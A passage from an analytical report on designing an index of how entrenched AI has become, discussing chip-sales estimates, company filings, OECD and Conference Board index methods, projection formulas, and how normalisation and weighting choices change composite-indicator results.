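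They record both the date each figure refers to and the date it became public. The gap can be long. OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million appeared in the press in August 2023, eight months after the year ended. A count of 50 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2023 became public only in September 2025. With both dates, it is possible to calculate the value an index would have had at the time, using only the figures then public. Without them, a test against past events would make the index look far too good, because it would rely on figures that came out after the events.

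The chip estimates are more elaborate. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, publishes its revenue every quarter but not the number of chips it sells. You, Somala and Edelman estimate the number as

*N* = *R* × *h* × *s* / *p*,

where *R* is Nvidia's revenue from computing products, *h* the share of it that comes from hardware, *s* the share of hardware revenue from one type of chip, and *p* that chip's average price.

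The number of A100 chips Nvidia sold in early 2022 can be estimated from its revenue and the chip's price. Nvidia took in $11.3 billion from computing products in the financial year that began at the end of January 2022, or about $2.83 billion a quarter. The record for the first calendar quarter covers only February and March, so only two thirds of that, $1.88 billion, counts. Between 95% and 99% of it came from hardware, and taking 97% leaves $1.83 billion. The A100 accounted for nearly all sales at the time. Press reports suggest a price between $10,000 and $15,000, and dividing by a middle value of $12,250 gives about 149,000 chips.

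You et al. use the revenue for the actual quarter and repeat the calculation many times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time. Their median is 147,645 chips, with a 90% range from 113,423 to 191,482. Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. The rough calculation above gives 122,000 chips at $15,000 each and 183,000 at $10,000. An A100 has a little under a third of the computing power of an H100, so they convert the quarter's sales to 46,554 H100 equivalents as a common unit.

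The range is wide, from 23% below the median to 30% above it, but this matters less for an index that tracks change. If the assumed prices are too high by the same proportion every year, the chip counts are too low by a constant proportion and the growth rate is still right. The growth rate could be wrong if the error changes over time, for example when a new type of chip comes out and nobody outside Nvidia knows its real price.

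Something like this may have happened with Blackwell, the chip generation Nvidia introduced in late 2024. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of the older Hopper generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China. (The slide showed 6 million Blackwells because Huang counted the two halves of each chip separately.) The model had estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total is only about 2% too low, but its count of the newer, more powerful chips is 15% too low, so it probably understated growth in computing power. The match for Hopper is also less impressive than it looks, because after fixing a bug that had made prices too high, the team found that their count exceeded Nvidia's and raised their price assumptions slightly to compensate.

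Chip numbers are harder to estimate for other manufacturers because they publish less. For Google's own chips, called TPUs, You and colleagues start with the AI revenue of Broadcom, which arranges their production. They subtract revenue from networking equipment and other customers, then divide by a chip price estimated from the cost of parts and an assumed profit margin. For Amazon, they start with two data centres that have about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips, which they judge to be roughly half the world's stock. Estimates for China's Huawei in 2025 range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 800,000 (the research firm SemiAnalysis). If the index is calculated separately for the United States and China, the Chinese value is therefore likely to be much less certain.

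These methods also change. In January 2026, the team concluded that Google had moved to newer chips faster than they had assumed. This raised their estimate of TPU computing power by 36%, but their estimate of the number of chips by only 5%. An index that added new quarters to the old series would have shown a jump caused only by the revision. Its builder should recalculate the whole history after each revision and keep the old version, so that users can see how much of a change came from new methods.

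Epoch AI's data on chip owners are based on its chip sales estimates and share their errors. Epoch AI stresses that the data cover ownership, not use, and that most frontier developers don't own the chips they train on. The data would therefore be a poor guide to how much computing power OpenAI can use. They are more useful for working out who would lose rental income in a halt and so might lobby against it.

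Epoch AI also tracks individual data centres through satellite images and company statements. One is Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses Trainium2 chips. Together, that site and another in Mississippi had 750,000 of the chips in June 2025 and about 1.3 million in January 2026. Satellite images can show construction long before a site generates revenue, so they provide a leading signal that doesn't depend on accounting rules. However, the updates are irregular, and the January total still used the June estimate for the Mississippi site. The dataset also covers only very large projects, so it can't replace a national figure for construction.

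### OECD.AI

The OECD.AI Index scores member countries on how well they carry out the organisation's 2019 recommendation on AI, which it revised in 2024. According to the OECD, the index has 28 indicators. They cover the recommendation's five policy areas:

- investment in AI research and development
- an inclusive environment of data, computing and other resources for AI
- governance and regulation that work across borders
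- skills and preparation for changes in the labour market
- international cooperation on trustworthy AI

A high score mostly means that a government is following good advice. Some of that advice would make a halt easier. Countries used to cooperating on AI would probably find it easier to agree on a treaty, and workers with broader skills could more easily do without AI tools. But heavy public investment in research gives a government more to lose from a halt. The sum of these indicators would have no clear relation to entrenchment, even if every indicator were perfect.

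The OECD's index also leaves out China and Taiwan, which aren't members. China has leading AI developers, and Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips. The Ukrainian National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary of the technical paper, mentions plans to extend the index to all members of the Global Partnership on AI, a wider group of countries. It also notes that the index is modular, so the OECD can add indicators as it develops them. Adding indicators would help governments that want an up-to-date ranking, but it would make a long time series harder to maintain.

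The observatory's separate indicators are more useful. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* counted 118 of them in 2024, covering 60 countries and including some live data feeds. The most relevant part is the catalogue of national strategies and policies, because a government that has built its industrial plans around AI has a political stake in continuing. But someone would have to read the policies, since a simple count gives a subsidy for data centres the same weight as a law restricting them.

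The OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page also lists a June 2026 analysis of chatbot use across countries, based on web traffic data from the company Similarweb. Traffic figures can be available quickly and don't rely on anyone's memory. But they miss people who use a model through a company's internal software, who may be the users who would find it hardest to stop.

### Why a country ranking cannot track one process

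Year-to-year changes in a country's vibrancy score cannot measure changes in entrenchment, because the scoring formula compares each country only with the others.

Private AI investment, for example, rose in 2025 by 160% in the United States, to $285.9 billion, and by 32% in China, to $12.4 billion. The United States would score 100 on this indicator in both 2024 and 2025 despite the increase. If the lowest country is close to zero, China's score would fall from about 8.5 to 4.3 even though its investment grew. If every country's investment doubled, no score would change.

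The formula does not work for a single world total, because the highest and lowest values are the same and the calculation divides by zero. An entrenchment index needs fixed reference points, such as the level in a chosen year, so that a rise in the measured quantity always raises the score.

Missing data also make the scores harder to compare across years. When no country has data for an indicator in some year, the Vibrancy Tool drops it and spreads its weight over the remaining indicators. When one country lacks data, its score depends on the median of the others. A country's total can therefore change because a survey ended or because other countries started reporting, and *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* advises caution in comparing years for this reason. These problems matter little for identifying which countries lead in 2026, but anyone assessing whether a halt has become harder since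 2024 should use the raw series instead of the scores.

### What only filings and official statistics can fill

None of the three publishers has a regular series on future commitments, and Epoch AI's chip data record purchases only after they happen, so an index builder has to take commitments from company filings. Large American companies must file within 40 days of the end of each of the first three quarters, and their accounts go back well before the AI boom. A person would have to check any figures a program extracts from the notes to the accounts. Private developers such as OpenAI don't have to file at all, so Epoch AI's collection of press reports is still the best option for them.

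Official statistics are the best source on customers and on building work. The Census Bureau surveys business use and publishes a monthly estimate of spending on data-centre construction, which doesn't depend on what technology companies choose to announce. The estimate covers the buildings but not the chips inside them, which cost more, and it doesn't separate sites that train new models from those that store files.

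No regular source covers what it would cost firms to work without AI or how much developers and customers expect to gain from the next model, which are two of the most important quantities. New surveys could measure both, though answers about expected gains would involve a lot of guesswork. The other indicators have usable sources, but an index builder would have to correct or at least report their flaws.

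| Indicator | Best source | How often | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | Company filings | Quarterly | Includes warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI |
| Purchase commitments and leases | Company filings | Quarterly | Suppliers and customers can both count the same chips |
| Data-centre construction | Census Bureau | Monthly | Leaves out chips and doesn't identify training sites |
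| Computing power sold | Chip data from You and colleagues | Quarterly | Depends on estimated prices; some chips are not yet running |
| Spending on developing new models | Company data from You and colleagues; filings where they exist | Irregular | Very few records |
| Private funding of AI companies | Stanford HAI, from Quid | Yearly | Doesn't separate outside investors from the industry's own suppliers |
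| Developers' revenue | Company filings; company data from You and colleagues for private firms | Quarterly; irregular | Press reports mix revenue with run-rates |
| Business use | Census Bureau | Every two weeks | Counts light and heavy users alike; new wording in late 2025 |
| Work done with AI | Survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming | Irregular | People misjudge how much time they save |
| Value to users | Experiment by Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Two rounds so far | Concerns a halt to use, in one country |
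| Firms' switching costs | None | Never | Needs a new survey |
| Expected gain from the next model | None | Never | Investment data give only an indirect estimate |
| Lobbying for and against limits on AI | Reports to Congress | Quarterly | Spending isn't divided by issue |
| Government backing for AI | Policy catalogue of the OECD | Irregular | A count ignores what each policy does |

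## How to combine leading and lagging signals

The best-known American system for following booms and recessions comes from the Conference Board, a nonprofit research group for businesses, which keeps leading and lagging signals apart. The Conference Board's *US Business Cycle Indicators* (2025) contains three separate indexes:

| Index | Components | Examples | When it usually turns |
|---|---|---|---|
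| Leading | 10 | Building permits, factory orders, share prices | About seven months before the economy |
| Coincident | 4 | Payroll employment, industrial production | With the economy |
| Lagging | 7 | Average length of unemployment, business loans | After the economy |

An AI version could put commitments, chip sales and data-centre construction in the leading index, and revenue and hours of work done with AI in the lagging one. It would have no coincident index, because that would require a direct measure of what a halt would cost today.

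### The arithmetic

The Conference Board's *Updating the Composite Indexes* sets out the calculation in four steps. The first is to find how much each component has changed since the previous month. For most components the formula is

*x* = 200 × (new − old) / (new + old).

This is a symmetric percentage change, which divides the change by the average of the two values instead of by the old one. The four biggest spenders' capex, about $410 billion in 2025 and a planned $740 billion in 2026, gives

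200 × (740 − 410) / (740 + 410) = 200 × 330 / 1,150 = 57.4.

The ordinary percentage change is 80%. If spending fell back to $410 billion in 2027, the ordinary change would be −45%, and adding the two changes would give a gain of 35 points even though spending was back where it started. The symmetric changes would be 57.4 and −57.4, which add up to zero.

The choice of formula hardly matters for the American economy. In the Conference Board's own example, the average factory working week drops from 41.8 hours to 41.4, a change of −0.96% by either method. The choice matters a great deal for AI spending, which changes much faster. The symmetric formula can never exceed 200, so a doubling scores 66.7 and an eightfold rise only 156. Logarithms have the same symmetry without the ceiling and would probably suit AI data better.

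An AI index also needs a rule for measuring changes in components that are already percentages. The Conference Board uses simple differences for interest rates. The share of European firms using AI rose from 13.5% to 20% in a year, which is a change of 6.5 percentage points as a simple difference but 38.8 under the symmetric formula.

The second step equalises the components' volatility so that the most volatile one does not dominate the index. It multiplies each monthly change by a factor, which is smaller for components that usually swing more. In the 2025 list, the factor is 0.2464 for factory hours and 0.0142 for new unemployment claims, so a 1% change in hours moves the index as much as a change of about 17% in claims.

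Suppose an AI index had only two components, commitments that typically swing by 40 points a year and working hours that typically swing by 5. Factors of 0.11 and 0.89 would give the two swings equal effect, since 40 × 0.11 and 5 × 0.89 are both about 4.4. This prevents a single huge contract from swamping everything else, but it takes no account of which component matters more to a halt. (Choosing weights for importance is a separate problem.)

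Estimating the usual size of a component's swings requires a long run of data. The Conference Board calculated the current factors for its leading index from more than 400 months of data, May 1990 to December 2023. Capex for the big technology companies from 2022 to 2026 gives four yearly changes, three of them from the same boom. Older filings would lengthen the series, but the swings of the 2010s are a poor guide to spending that now nearly doubles in a year.

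In the third step, the Conference Board adds up the adjusted changes and corrects the trend so that the leading and lagging indexes grow at the same long-run rate as the coincident index. In its example, the components add up to 0.09 and the correction is −0.03, leaving 0.06. The fourth step applies that growth to the previous month's level, raising the index from 105.2 to 105.26.

An AI index should leave out the trend correction. The Conference Board is looking for turning points, so it loses little by adjusting its three indexes to share one trend. An entrenchment index needs to show the trend itself, including whether spending is growing faster than dependence year after year, and the correction would remove that information.

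An AI index could treat its slower surveys the way the Conference Board treats late data. When a component has not arrived in time, the Conference Board uses a statistical model to estimate it from its own past values, then replaces the estimate once the real figure appears. The AI index should not use capital spending to fill gaps in customer data, because the lagging index would then follow the leading one by construction.

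### A false alarm

The Conference Board's leading index began a long fall in the spring of 2022. That December, the Board forecast that a recession would begin around the end of 2022 or early in 2023 (Ozyildirim, 2022, *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession*), but none came. By July 2023 the index had fallen for 15 months in a row, and CFO Dive reported a new forecast of a recession from the third quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. In November, after 19 monthly falls, Justyna Zabinska-La Monica of the Conference Board told Marketplace (2023) that the timeframe seemed to have been shifting. The Conference Board's *LEI for the U.S. Inched Down in December* (2024) then forecast that the economy would shrink in the second and third quarters of 2024.

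A month later, the Conference Board (2024) withdrew the recession forecast. The index was still falling, and had fallen faster in January than in December. But the Conference Board's rule of thumb requires both that the index has dropped over six months at an annual rate of more than 4.4% and that most of its components have weakened. Six of the ten components had now improved, so the second condition no longer held. Soon afterwards, the Conference Board reported the index's first monthly rise in two years.

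The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index (LEI) for the US Declined in September* reported the signal again that autumn, but cautioned that the economy might only slow. In August 2025 the index was down at an annual rate of about 5.5% and only two components had risen, which meets both conditions. This time the Conference Board expected the expansion to continue.

Zabinska-La Monica said the recession did not happen because consumers spent much more than expected. Others blamed the index's components. Ned Davis Research, an investment research firm quoted by Business Insider, argued that the index relies on goods data, such as factory orders and new houses, and therefore missed the economy's acceleration in the second half of 2023. Yardeni QuickTakes, an investment newsletter, pointed out that consumers had shifted their spending from goods to services in mid-2022, leaving manufacturing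 weak while the rest of the economy grew.

These explanations are compatible, but a better list of components might not have been enough. Axios' *America's recession indicators are more busted than ever* (2024) describes two simpler signals that failed in the same period. An inverted yield curve, in which short-term government borrowing costs more than long-term borrowing, had preceded recessions for half a century, but the curve had been inverted for two years without a recession. GDP also shrank for two consecutive quarters in 2022, a common rule of thumb for a recession, while employment and incomes held up. The yield curve is weak support, because the gap between long and short interest rates is itself one of the leading index's ten components.

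The Conference Board has changed the components of its leading index before. According to Haver Analytics, 40% of the series in the index in the 1980s and 1990s are no longer in it. An AI index would need such changes sooner. If developers moved from buying chips to renting them, or from training models to running them, a dollar of spending would no longer have the same connection to a halt, but the index might keep rising smoothly through the change.

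### Nothing to check the lead against

Everyone could see that the Conference Board's forecast had failed, because recessions have official dates. A committee at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when each American recession began and ended. It dated the recession around the 2008 financial crisis, for example, from December 2007 to June 2009. People can therefore check a claim that an index turns seven months ahead of a recession.

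*Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) shows how a list of recession dates can be used to test and retrain detectors. It develops an algorithm that chooses among recession detectors by how well they would have performed on periods outside their training data. In these tests, the algorithm detected all six recessions and raised one false alarm, during the job-market slowdown of 2023 and 2024. Once the training data included that slowdown, labelled as no recession, the chosen detector gave it a recession probability of zero. This doesn't prove skill, since the detector had been trained on the answer, but the retraining was possible only because the list of dates supplied that answer.

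Entrenchment has no such dates. No committee announces when a country became dependent on AI, and no government has tried to halt frontier training and found that it could not. If commitments rise in 2026 and nothing dramatic follows by 2028, the data could fit either a false alarm or entrenchment that happened without a visible event.

As a weaker check, an index builder could test whether commitments in one year predict revenue, or hours of work done with AI, a year or two later. If they do, this would show that building comes before use and help to set the length of the lead. It would not show that use makes a halt harder.

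### Two indexes and the gap between them

The simplest design copies the Conference Board and publishes a leading and a lagging index side by side. Both start at 100 in the same year. Dividing the first by the second gives a measure of the gap, or how far building has run ahead of dependence since then. These invented figures follow a boom that fails:

| Year | Leading index | Lagging index | Gap (leading ÷ lagging) | Average of the two |
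|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 180 | 120 | 1.50 | 150 |
| 3 | 200 | 160 | 1.25 | 180 |
| 4 | 140 | 220 | 0.64 | 180 |
| 5 | 60 | 230 | 0.26 | 145 |

In year 2 companies are building much faster than customers are coming to rely on AI. The gap narrows in year 3 because customers are catching up, and again in year 4 mainly because spending has collapsed. The gap alone can't distinguish these two causes, so it is only useful alongside the two indexes it comes from.

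The gap has a precedent of sorts. The Conference Board reports the ratio of its coincident index to its lagging one, and NDR's *Indexes of Leading, Coincident and Lagging Indicators* treats that ratio as an alternative leading index. (NDR is Ned Davis Research, the critic of the main one.)

With real AI data, the gap depends heavily on what goes into each index. OpenAI's quarterly revenue, for example, nearly tripled in a year. If that is the lagging signal and the big four's capex, up about 80%, is the leading one, the gap shrinks by 40%. If the leading signal is instead Alphabet's commitments, which rose almost eightfold, the gap more than doubles. Much of that rise probably came from longer contracts, so capex is the better choice here, but someone who wanted to show an alarming gap could easily do so by choosing a different signal.

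The gap also depends on the starting year. A value of 1.00 means only that the two signals have the same ratio as they did that year. If companies were already overbuilding then, a steady gap would not show it.

### Turning commitments into a projection

A second design gives up on comparing two indexes and uses the leading signals to forecast the lagging one. It follows a stock, *K*, which is the value of AI equipment in service and stands in for how much customers depend on it:

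*K*<sub>next year</sub> = (1 − *d*)*K* + *pC*.

Here *d* is depreciation, the share of the stock that wears out or becomes obsolete in a year, *C* is new commitments falling due in that year, and *p* is the share of them that companies actually carry out. Suppose the stock is worth $1,000 billion, a fifth of it wears out each year, and companies carry out 90% of $740 billion in commitments. Next year's stock, in billions of dollars, is

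(1 − 0.2) × 1,000 + 0.9 × 740 = 800 + 666 = 1,466.

If companies stopped spending, the stock would shrink to 800 after one year, 640 after two and 512 after three, about half its original size.

In an intermediate case, companies hold the stock at $1,000 billion by replacing only the $200 billion that wears out, which takes 200 / 0.9, or about $222 billion, of commitments. Commitments could therefore fall by 70%, from $740 billion to $222 billion, without reducing the stock. The press would call that a crash, and investors would feel it as one, but customers would have as much AI equipment available as before.

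The projection's accuracy depends on *p* and *d*. If a credit squeeze cut *p* to 0.5, next year's stock would be 1,170. Because chip lifetimes are uncertain, *d* could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half. After three years without spending, the stock would be 579 at the low value of *d* and 125 at the high one. It would be more honest to publish this range than a single figure.

An index builder can correct *p* from later company accounts, which isn't possible for most inputs to an entrenchment index. Companies report what they owe in each coming year, and afterwards they report what they paid. An index builder could also use several values of *p*, because a signed lease is much firmer than a spending plan. If $500 billion of the commitments were binding, with *p* at 0.95, and the other $240 billion were plans, with *p* at 0.6, the stock would reach about 1,419. But a value of *p* estimated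 during a boom will be too high for a bust, when many companies cancel at once for the same reasons, so the formula is least reliable when people would most want to use it.

*C* contains only one year's payments. Counting all $3 trillion of reported commitments in a single year would raise the stock to 3,500, even though much of that money isn't due until the 2030s or later.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that dependence rises and falls with the stock of equipment. Companies may build capacity that nobody uses, and customers' habits last longer than the chips. An insurer that has dismissed its claims assessors does not get them back when a server wears out. If spending stopped for three years, the formula would show dependence falling by half, while the insurer would be competing with other customers for the remaining computing power. The projection therefore needs a lagging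 index as a check. If use held up while the stock of equipment declined, that would suggest customers could not easily leave.

### Extracting a common factor

The third design leaves the combining to statistics. A common-factor model assumes that all the indicators reflect one hidden quantity. In its simplest form,

*x*<sub>it</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>*f*<sub>t</sub> + *e*<sub>it</sub>,

where *x*<sub>it</sub> is indicator *i* at time *t*, *f*<sub>t</sub> the hidden factor, λ<sub>i</sub> how strongly the indicator responds to it, and *e*<sub>it</sub> everything peculiar to that indicator. A computer estimates the factor from the way the indicators move together. Those that move closely with the others count for a lot, and those that go their own way count for little. The attraction is obvious, since nobody has to choose the weights.

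The method needs long data series, which don't exist for AI. A yearly series that began in 2022 has five values. If two such series have a correlation of 0.8, the usual 95% range for the true correlation runs from −0.28 to 0.99, so they might be nearly identical or mildly opposed. Quarterly series with the same starting date and correlation have about 19 values so far and a range of 0.54 to 0.92. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats quarters as independent, while one quarter's spending is largely a continuation of the last. A model with twelve indicators relies on 66 such correlations.

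Nearly everything to do with AI has risen since 2022, so a factor model would give a high weight to any series that followed this shared trend, even one with no bearing on a halt, such as the number of podcasts about AI. Using changes instead of levels removes the trend but leaves even less data. Leading and lagging signals add another difficulty because they move at different times. More elaborate models can allow for the delays, but each delay is another number to estimate.

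Recession researchers say they have too little data, though they have far more than is available on AI. *Creating Disasters* (2023) counts only eight American recessions between January 1965 and January 2023, so it trains a neural network to generate artificial histories of bond yields as extra data, and describes the results as promising. This method would do little for AI, because the network would have to learn from a single boom and could not generate a kind of bust it had never seen.

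Even with longer series, the model would have problems. Chip sales, capex and developers' revenue can all record the same money as it passes from one company to the next, so they would move together for accounting reasons, and the model would give them more weight as a result. It would give no weight to firms' switching costs, which nobody surveys. The resulting index would probably be a decent measure of the AI industry's size, but an entrenchment index is supposed to measure more than size.

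### Which design for which use

For a regular public index, the two separate series are the best choice. They require the fewest assumptions, and each remains meaningful if the other breaks down. They would also suit a financial supervisor, who needs to notice a fall in commitments quickly and can consider customers later.

The projection is better for decisions about a particular future date. A treaty negotiator who expects talks to take three years needs an estimate of dependence when they end, and a legislator weighing a delay wants to know what harm the delay would do. Both should see several projections, with high and low values of *p* and *d*, because a single projection would look far more certain than it is. The common-factor model has no good use yet, except perhaps as an exercise for researchers who want to see which indicators duplicate one another.

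None of these designs averages the leading and lagging signals, although that would be the easiest way to get one number. In the invented boom above, the average is 180 in both year 3 and year 4, so someone watching only the average would miss a 30% fall in the leading index. The average doesn't fall until year 5, when the collapse is well under way. High compensability, which lets a strong score on one indicator make up for a weak one on another, is always a risk in a composite index. It would be especially harmful here because the best available sign that a boom is about to fail is that the two kinds of signal move in opposite directions.

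The Conference Board's false alarm about a recession is a real example. Its *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August* (2023) reports that the leading index fell 3.8% over six months while the coincident index rose 0.8%. Averaging the two would have given a fall of 1.5%, suggesting a mild decline that was not happening. Because the indexes were published separately, readers could see that the predicted recession had not reached jobs, incomes or production, and could start to doubt the prediction.

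An average would also mix up the two kinds of halt, since hours of work done with AI matter mainly for a halt to use, while commitments matter partly for a halt to training. A government planning to stop only training could not tell from an average of 180 whether resistance would come from a few indebted companies or from millions of users.

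## Scaling, weighting and adding up the indicators

Even when leading and lagging signals go into separate indices, each index must combine indicators with different units. Capital spending is measured in dollars and AI use in shares of working hours, so the two can't be added directly. The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides index-building into ten steps. Two of them address this problem: normalisation, which puts indicators on a common scale, and weighting and aggregation, which set how much each indicator counts and how to combine them.

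### Dollars and percentages on one scale

The most common method of normalisation is min-max scaling, which the Vibrancy Tool uses. The lowest value scores 0 and the highest scores 100. An index that follows one country over time would take the lowest and highest values from that country's own past. If a series rises every year, its latest value always scores 100, whether it grew by 2% or doubled. Each new year also changes the scores of all the years between the first and the last. The table shows the scores this formula would have given in three successive years, using Wachter and Wachter's capex figures for the five biggest spenders.

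| Year | Capex ($ billion) | Score calculated in 2025 | Score calculated in 2026 | Score calculated in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 226 | 31 | 12 | 8 |
| 2025 | 381 | 100 | 38 | 24 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | – | 100 | 64 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | – | – | 100 |

The 2025 spending score would be 100 when first published but 38 a year later. The OECD handbook accepts this drawback of the method and tells designers to recalculate old scores whenever new data arrive. This keeps scores comparable across years, but published scores become outdated with each update.

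Z-scores have the same weakness. They measure how far a value lies from the average, in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

*z* = (*x* − mean) / standard deviation.

With data up to 2025, capex for that year has a z-score of 1.35, well above average. Adding the 2026 forecast cuts that score to 0.01. The handbook suggests fixing the mean and spread across countries in a starting year, but an index for a single country has no such spread. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) adds that z-scores may work badly when a few values are far larger than the rest, as they are in most AI series.

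Taking logarithms of such series turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in capex between 2025 and 2026 is about as large as a rise from $190 billion to $381 billion would be. This is useful for comparing growth rates but less suitable for measuring what a halt would cost, because a given absolute increase counts for less when the starting level is higher. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026) explains that index-makers often take the logarithm of income because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. There is no comparable reason to think that losing a second trillion dollars would matter less to a country than losing the first.

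The remaining method uses fixed goalposts, a minimum and maximum that the designer chooses in advance and leaves alone. The Human Development Index does this. UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025), from the United Nations Development Programme, set the goalposts for life expectancy at 20 and 85 years and those for yearly income at $100 and $75,000 a person. A country with a life expectancy of 72 therefore scores

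100 × (72 − 20) / (85 − 20) = 80,

and it will still score 80 for that year when the figures for later years come out.

UNDP describes its lower goalposts as "natural zeros" and its upper ones as "aspirational targets". AI spending has a natural zero, but there is no target level of entrenchment to aim for, so the designer has to use judgement to set the upper goalpost. If it proves too low, the designer can let scores run past 100, because capping them there would hide further growth. Trimming extreme values, which the handbook recommends considering, would also hide growth, because the most extreme value in a rising series is usually the newest.

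A natural zero also matters because, without one, the choice of scale can change the result. In the handbook's example, a country's score rises if the designer measures temperature in Celsius and falls if the designer uses Fahrenheit, because the two scales put zero in different places. Dollars and hours have a natural zero, but opinion survey scales do not. If firms' average answer about their dependence on AI goes from 3 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, it rises by a third. If the designer numbers the same answers from 0 to 4, the average goes from 2 to 3 and rises by half.

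### What a weight does

Two invented states show how much the weights matter. State A is in a boom but has few users so far. State B has been through a crash, but its people and firms use AI heavily. Each has a score from 0 to 100 for commitments, revenue and integration.

| | Commitments | Revenue | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| State B | 20 | 60 | 60 |

Whoever chooses the weights can determine which state ranks as more entrenched. With equal weights, states A and B both average 46.7. Weights of 50%, 25% and 25% give A 55 and B 40. Weights of 20%, 40% and 40% reverse the order, giving A 40 and B 52.

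Equal weights favor whichever kind of indicator the designer includes most of, so they are less neutral than they look. Suppose an index has six series on spending, two on revenue and one on integration, roughly in proportion to the data available. Equal weights then give spending two thirds of the total and integration a ninth. A designer can avoid this by grouping the indicators first and weighting the groups.

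Another way to set the weights is to ask experts, much as Stanford's team did for the Vibrancy Tool. In a "budget allocation", each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the weights are the averages. The OECD handbook says this works for up to 10 or 12 indicators, beyond which people start to contradict themselves. It also warns that experts may give points to whatever they think needs urgent action. A campaigner might well give 60 points to commitments because they are rising fastest. At the top level of an index, where the choice is between broad social aims, the handbook favours asking ordinary voters instead. There is a good case for that here, since how much a shareholder's loss should count relative to a worker's is not a technical question.

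The choice of method can change the results a lot. The handbook's running example is the Technology Achievement Index, which scores countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. Among 23 countries, South Korea ranks fifth with equal weights, fourth with a budget allocation, and second when experts compare the indicators two at a time.

Principal component analysis, like a common-factor model, takes the weights from the data. It picks the weights that make the weighted sum of the indicators vary most, but that sum may not measure what matters most. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tried it on ten invented countries with two environmental and three social indicators. One country had the worst environmental scores and fairly good social ones. Because the two kinds of indicator moved in opposite directions, the analysis gave the environmental ones negative weights and ranked that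 country first. Most of the other methods that use the size of the scores ranked it ninth or tenth. The same could happen with AI data if, after a crash, commitments fell while use kept growing. One of them could get a negative weight, and a collapse in spending might then raise the index.

### A weight is a rate of exchange

Behind all three methods lies a belief about what weights are. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *Tools for Composite Indicators Building*, an early version of the handbook, state the usual view, that weights commonly represent the relative importance of each indicator. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, prove that in an additive index they cannot. Such an index is a weighted sum:

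*I* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*x*<sub>n</sub>.

If indicator *j* falls by one point, the index falls by *w*<sub>j</sub>. To restore the index, another indicator *k* must rise by *w*<sub>j</sub>/*w*<sub>k</sub> points. The weights therefore determine only how much of one indicator makes up for a loss in another.

Suppose commitments have a weight of 50% and integration a weight of 25%, and that 100 points means $1,000 billion a year for commitments and 50% of working hours for integration. A one-point fall in commitments, or $10 billion, is then offset by a two-point rise in integration, or 1% of all working hours. If the designer raises the upper goalpost for commitments to $2,000 billion and leaves the weights alone, the same rise in integration offsets a fall of $20 billion. Each dollar now counts for half as much, even though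 nobody has changed their mind about how important commitments are. An expert who gave commitments 50 points out of 100 without knowing the goalposts could not have known how many dollars of commitments would offset a given change in working hours.

Munda and Nardo recommend setting the weights by finding pairs of situations that people judge to be equal. A panel might agree, for example, that a halt would be equally hard with commitments at 60 and integration at 20, or with commitments at 40 and integration at 30. Then

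60*w*<sub>c</sub> + 20*w*<sub>i</sub> = 40*w*<sub>c</sub> + 30*w*<sub>i</sub>,

so *w*<sub>i</sub> is twice *w*<sub>c</sub>. If a second comparison shows that revenue counts the same as commitments, the weights are 25% for commitments, 25% for revenue and 50% for integration. Three indicators need two such judgements, and twelve would need eleven. Munda and Nardo admit that the method is very hard to use in practice and assumes that nobody doubts the scores themselves. But a rough version is still a useful check on any set of weights. Anyone who proposes equal weights for commitments, revenue and integration should be willing to say that a halt would be exactly as hard in State A as in State B.

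### Counting the same thing twice

Two indicators that move together act like one indicator with the combined weight of both. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who scores staff on publications, teaching and administration and gives each a weight of one third. The three scores have the same spread, but teaching and administration are correlated, which means that people who do well on one tend to do well on the other. Paruolo and colleagues measure an indicator's influence by its squared correlation with the final score. If teaching and administration have a correlation of ρ with each other and none with publications, each of them has

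(1 + ρ)<sup>2</sup>

times the influence of publications. When ρ is 0.7, that is 2.9 times. A lecturer could fairly complain that research had become almost optional under a formula that appears to treat it equally.

Differences in spread can matter even more. If the three scores are uncorrelated but the variance of publications (the square of the standard deviation) is seven times that of the others, publications have 49 times the influence of either. Commitments would outweigh working hours in the same way unless the index used an adjustment like the Conference Board's volatility factors.

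Correlation alone can't show which indicators to drop. The OECD handbook describes an index of how ready firms are for online business, in which the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88. These shares might be two measures of one thing, or measures of two different things that spread together. Most pairs of AI series since 2022 will also be highly correlated. Chip sales and capex are largely the same money, so an index should not count both at full weight. Capex and time saved at work are different things, even if the two series move together.

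The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an indicator dominates an index if its correlation with the total is above 0.95, and has too little influence if the correlation is between −0.3 and 0.3. A designer can use these limits to pick out indicators to re-examine, but applying them mechanically to AI data would flag almost every indicator as dominant during the boom.

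### Averages, minimums and maximums

The rule for adding up determines how much compensability an index allows. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe a family of rules that runs from full compensation to none. With equal weights, it is

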